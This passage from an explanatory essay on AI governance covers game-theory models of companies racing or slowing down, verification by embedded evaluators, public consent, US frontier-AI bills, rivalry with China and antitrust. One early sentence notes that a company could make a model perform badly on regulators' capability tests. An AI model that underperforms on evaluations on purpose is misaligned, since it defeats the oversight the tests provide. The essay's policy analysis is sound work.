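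Regulators could limit measured capabilities instead, but models quickly become too capable for existing tests to measure, and a company could make a model do badly on the tests regulators use. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a workable agreement would probably have to track both computing power and capabilities.

### When two companies would slow down together

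Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety staff shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. ABC News quotes him as writing that safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". A simple game shows what kind of trap this might be. Suppose only two companies, A and B, exist, and each must choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a result that company prefers.

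| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to slow together and get 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it.

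If each company fears that even the winner of the race could die in the resulting catastrophe, it may value winning alone at only 2. It would then slow down if it was sure the other would too, but it would still race if it expected the other to race. Amodei, Altman and Pachocki talk as though they are in this situation, and if so, their main problem is trust.

Verification can produce the same change even if winning alone is still worth 4. Suppose the companies agree to slow, and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a company that secretly races. When they catch it, the other company starts racing as well, and both end up with 1. If they miss it, the cheat gets 4 and the honest company gets 0. The averages are these:

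| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0.5, B gets 2.5 |
| **A races** | A gets 2.5, B gets 0.5 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A company that cheats while the other slows down can now expect 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get from keeping the agreement. In general, if the chance of detection is *d*, it can expect 4 − 3*d* from cheating, so keeping the agreement is better when *d* is more than one third.

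Better detection also reduces how much the companies have to trust each other. When inspectors catch half of all cheats, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. When they catch 90%, A should slow down even if it thinks B is only 6% likely to, because A will almost certainly find out in time if it was wrong.

Anthropic's conditional promises to delay also depend on checks of this kind, because they refer to what its rivals can show. The game leaves out much else, including the number of players. A third company that doesn't take part can make the first two start racing again.

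### What inspectors would have to see

Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from another continent, and satellites can photograph missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company can also spread training over several sites, or improve an existing model in many small steps. If Kaplan is right about algorithms, the most important advance in a given year might be a few pages of code, which satellites cannot detect.

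This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for checking any agreement. These evaluators can read the code, talk to researchers and see what the chips are doing, but only at companies that let them in. They also need to be free to report what they find. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to see more than Anthropic let METR publish.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The game supports his objection. Suppose a government imposes a 2-point fine on any company that inspectors catch racing. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine is 1 point. Racing then brings a company 1.5 points if the other company slows and 0 if it races, while slowing brings 3 and 0.5 points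 respectively. Each company now does best by slowing whatever the other does, so neither has to trust its rival.

Private evaluators can help companies that already want to cooperate, but only a government can do much about one that doesn't.

### Asking the public

If companies agreed on a pace, they would still be choosing it for everyone else. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangers from powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include Hinton and Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

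The statement puts the burden of proof on companies, which may not build superintelligence until they have persuaded both scientists and the public. Amodei's plan lets them build at a careful pace unless someone finds a reason to hold back. The statement is much closer to the ordinary idea of consent, which requires more than the absence of an objection.

Both conditions are vague, however. Researchers disagree about nearly everything about superintelligence, and the statement doesn't define how much agreement would count as a consensus. It also bans a kind of system that nobody can identify for certain in advance, so a company might break the ban with a model that it expected to be only slightly better than its last.

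In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute released alongside the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported the present fast and unregulated development. The institute has an interest in this result, and few people will tell a pollster that they want something before it is proven safe. The gap is too large to come from the question's wording alone, but the survey covered one country, and most respondents had probably never thought about the trade-off with medical progress.

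Opposition to data centres is more concrete. 底线思维 cites a Gallup poll in which about seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area, and adds that such opposition has led to the cancellation of several projects. These people may be thinking about electricity bills or noise, so their opposition is poor evidence of their views on superintelligence. But local planning is one of the few areas where the public can refuse something that AI companies want.

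Sloan doubts that the larger question will ever excite voters. He writes that the consequences of misaligned AI are real, but that the issue is so abstract it "might as well be experimental poetry". If he is right, politicians will have little reason to act on the 64%.

### Can everyone be asked?

A person who refused superintelligence on behalf of humanity would be deciding for eight billion people, whereas a patient who refuses an operation decides only for one. If one person in a million said no, there would be 8,000 refusals, so a rule that everybody must agree is the same as a permanent ban. The rule would also leave out children and people who aren't born yet, who have more at stake than anyone.

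In practice, societies rarely require everyone's consent to a shared risk. They let an elected government decide, and they protect individuals through courts, compensation and the right to vote the government out. This is a reasonable substitute for unanimous consent when the risk comes from an airport or a power station. It works less well for superintelligence, because one country's voters would be accepting a risk for people who can't vote there, and because nobody could reverse the decision at the next election if it went badly.

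Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Members of such assemblies are usually chosen by lot and spend weeks hearing from experts and discussing the question together. This addresses the main weakness of polls, because members would have thought about the question before answering it.

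An assembly of 1,000 people that matched the world's population would also distribute power very differently from today. India and China would each have more than 170 members, and the United States, where the leading companies are based, would have about 40. That seems fair for a risk that everyone shares, but it is also a good reason to expect the American government to ignore the assembly, which could not enforce its decisions. Even so, a clear verdict against a company would make it harder for that company to say it was acting in humanity's interest.

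### Does delay need consent too?

Someone who is seriously ill might object that nobody asked for their consent to a slowdown either. If AI would have brought a cure in time, they could die because of the delay. Amodei clearly takes this concern seriously, as he mentions in the same essay that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

A company can take longer over its next AI model without anyone's consent, just as a drug firm can decide not to develop a drug. People may criticise the decision, but they had no claim on the product. A government ban is different because it stops others from acting, as when a drug ban prevents willing developers from offering a treatment to willing patients. A government that imposes a ban owes the public reasons, a fair procedure and a way to change the decision.

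Delaying AI doesn't necessarily require as strong a mandate as building it. Regulators keep untested drugs from dying patients without asking each patient for permission, and most people accept this if the rules are reasonable. Delay leaves people with the risks they already face, while launching the AI adds a new one. A society can also end a delay whenever it likes, although that doesn't help those who die in the meantime. The case for an equal standard would be stronger if the cures were close and certain and the danger were remote, but neither is true at present.

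A democratic majority seems enough to justify a temporary slowdown, while a launch that might kill everyone should require much wider agreement. Long delays are harder to judge. A 40-year ban would determine what happens to most adults now alive, and its supporters would need to keep persuading people as the harm from the delay grew.

### Who would decide under the American bills

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

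| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Who would decide the pace |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Mostly the companies, unless the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | The government, one release at a time |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | The government, with courts settling who pays for harm |
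| Amodei's plan | Outside evaluators, then agreed limits | The companies together, with governments' support |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | A ban until two conditions hold | Scientists and the public, each with a veto |

Chan and colleagues set out three priorities for governments: visibility into how far companies have automated their research, the ability to constrain that automation, and preparation to help society cope better if progress accelerates anyway.

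The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest on visibility, because evaluators inside a company could see research models that customers never use. This matters more for the singularity than for most AI risks, because a company can use a powerful model to build its successor for months before it sells either one. Approval under the MONITOR Act comes at release, which may be after the model has done its most important work.

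Only the draft SAFE AI Act, as Transformer describes it, deals directly with speed. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is close to what Amodei wants the companies to agree to. Blocking individual models is a cruder tool, because a company could pass every test with a series of slightly better models and still advance dangerously fast.

All three proposals give preparation less attention than the other two priorities. It includes work that no AI regulator can do alone, such as stockpiling medical supplies or helping hospitals install security updates. It also has an advantage over the other two, because a country can prepare without its rivals' cooperation and will benefit even if the forecasts of rapid acceleration are wrong.

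Time may be a larger obstacle than the content of the bills. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, four months earlier. Any of the bills would also normally need the signature of President Trump, who thinks the concerns are exaggerated.

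### Rivals and favourites

The most common objection to slowing down is that someone else will catch up. Suppose the leading company is a year away from a dangerous capability, and a rival that won't cooperate is six months behind. If the leader works at half speed, it will need two years, but the rival will get there in 18 months, so the capability is delayed by only six months. The leader can't delay it by more than the length of its lead by slowing down, unless the rival depends on the leader's discoveries or on chips that others can withhold.

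Amodei wants an extra year or two. If American companies lead Chinese companies by only months, they can't gain that much time by cooperating with each other, and the global agreement that he treats as the hardest step becomes essential.

China has its own reasons for suspicion. 底线思维 argues that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that international standards and outside audits would turn the industry's current ranking into law. It advises China to keep its own pace and to treat safety as a skill to master. The complaint is reasonable. An agreement that froze the American lead would give China little except a lower risk of catastrophe, so American negotiators would probably have to offer more, such as a share in the benefits or equal access to the inspections.

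Smaller American companies could make a similar complaint about the leading companies. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, because customers usually pay more for less. ABC News reports that Amodei's plan might involve government waivers for safety agreements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies can already do more joint safety work than participants in the debate suggest.

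The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to several contributors and offered, as one possible answer, that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly designed cooperation. If so, the companies could start on shared tests and incident reports now, without a waiver. A joint limit on speed is more legally doubtful, because it restricts what the companies compete on. That is a reason to let a public body set the limit, after hearing from the companies it would bind and those it might shut out.

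A public body can be unfair too. The proposed regulator would be part of the Commerce Department, whose head the president appoints. Officials could delay one company's model for months while quickly approving a rival's, and secrecy about dangerous capabilities would make the favouritism hard to prove. Published tests, equal deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce this danger but not remove it. Even so, companies that set their own pace are certain to favour themselves.

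### A call to slow down before a share sale

Critics also doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The leader has the most to gain if everyone agrees to hold their positions. Karpf noted elsewhere that Amodei was very concerned about the danger, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, asked who sets the pace, which Amodei's first step leaves open because a company that volunteers for inspection still chooses its own speed.

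Amodei's argument could be correct even if it is convenient. Coxon, who had just left Anthropic and was not promoting its shares, gave much the same warning, and the staff letter came two months before the essay. Suspicion about Amodei's motives is a better reason to distrust his choice of referee than to distrust his account of the danger.

Amodei could answer it most convincingly by accepting limits that require Anthropic to give something up, even if its rivals don't accept them. Letting evaluators publish findings that the company would rather hide, or delaying a profitable model when they aren't satisfied, would be a much bigger sacrifice than giving them desks and laptops.
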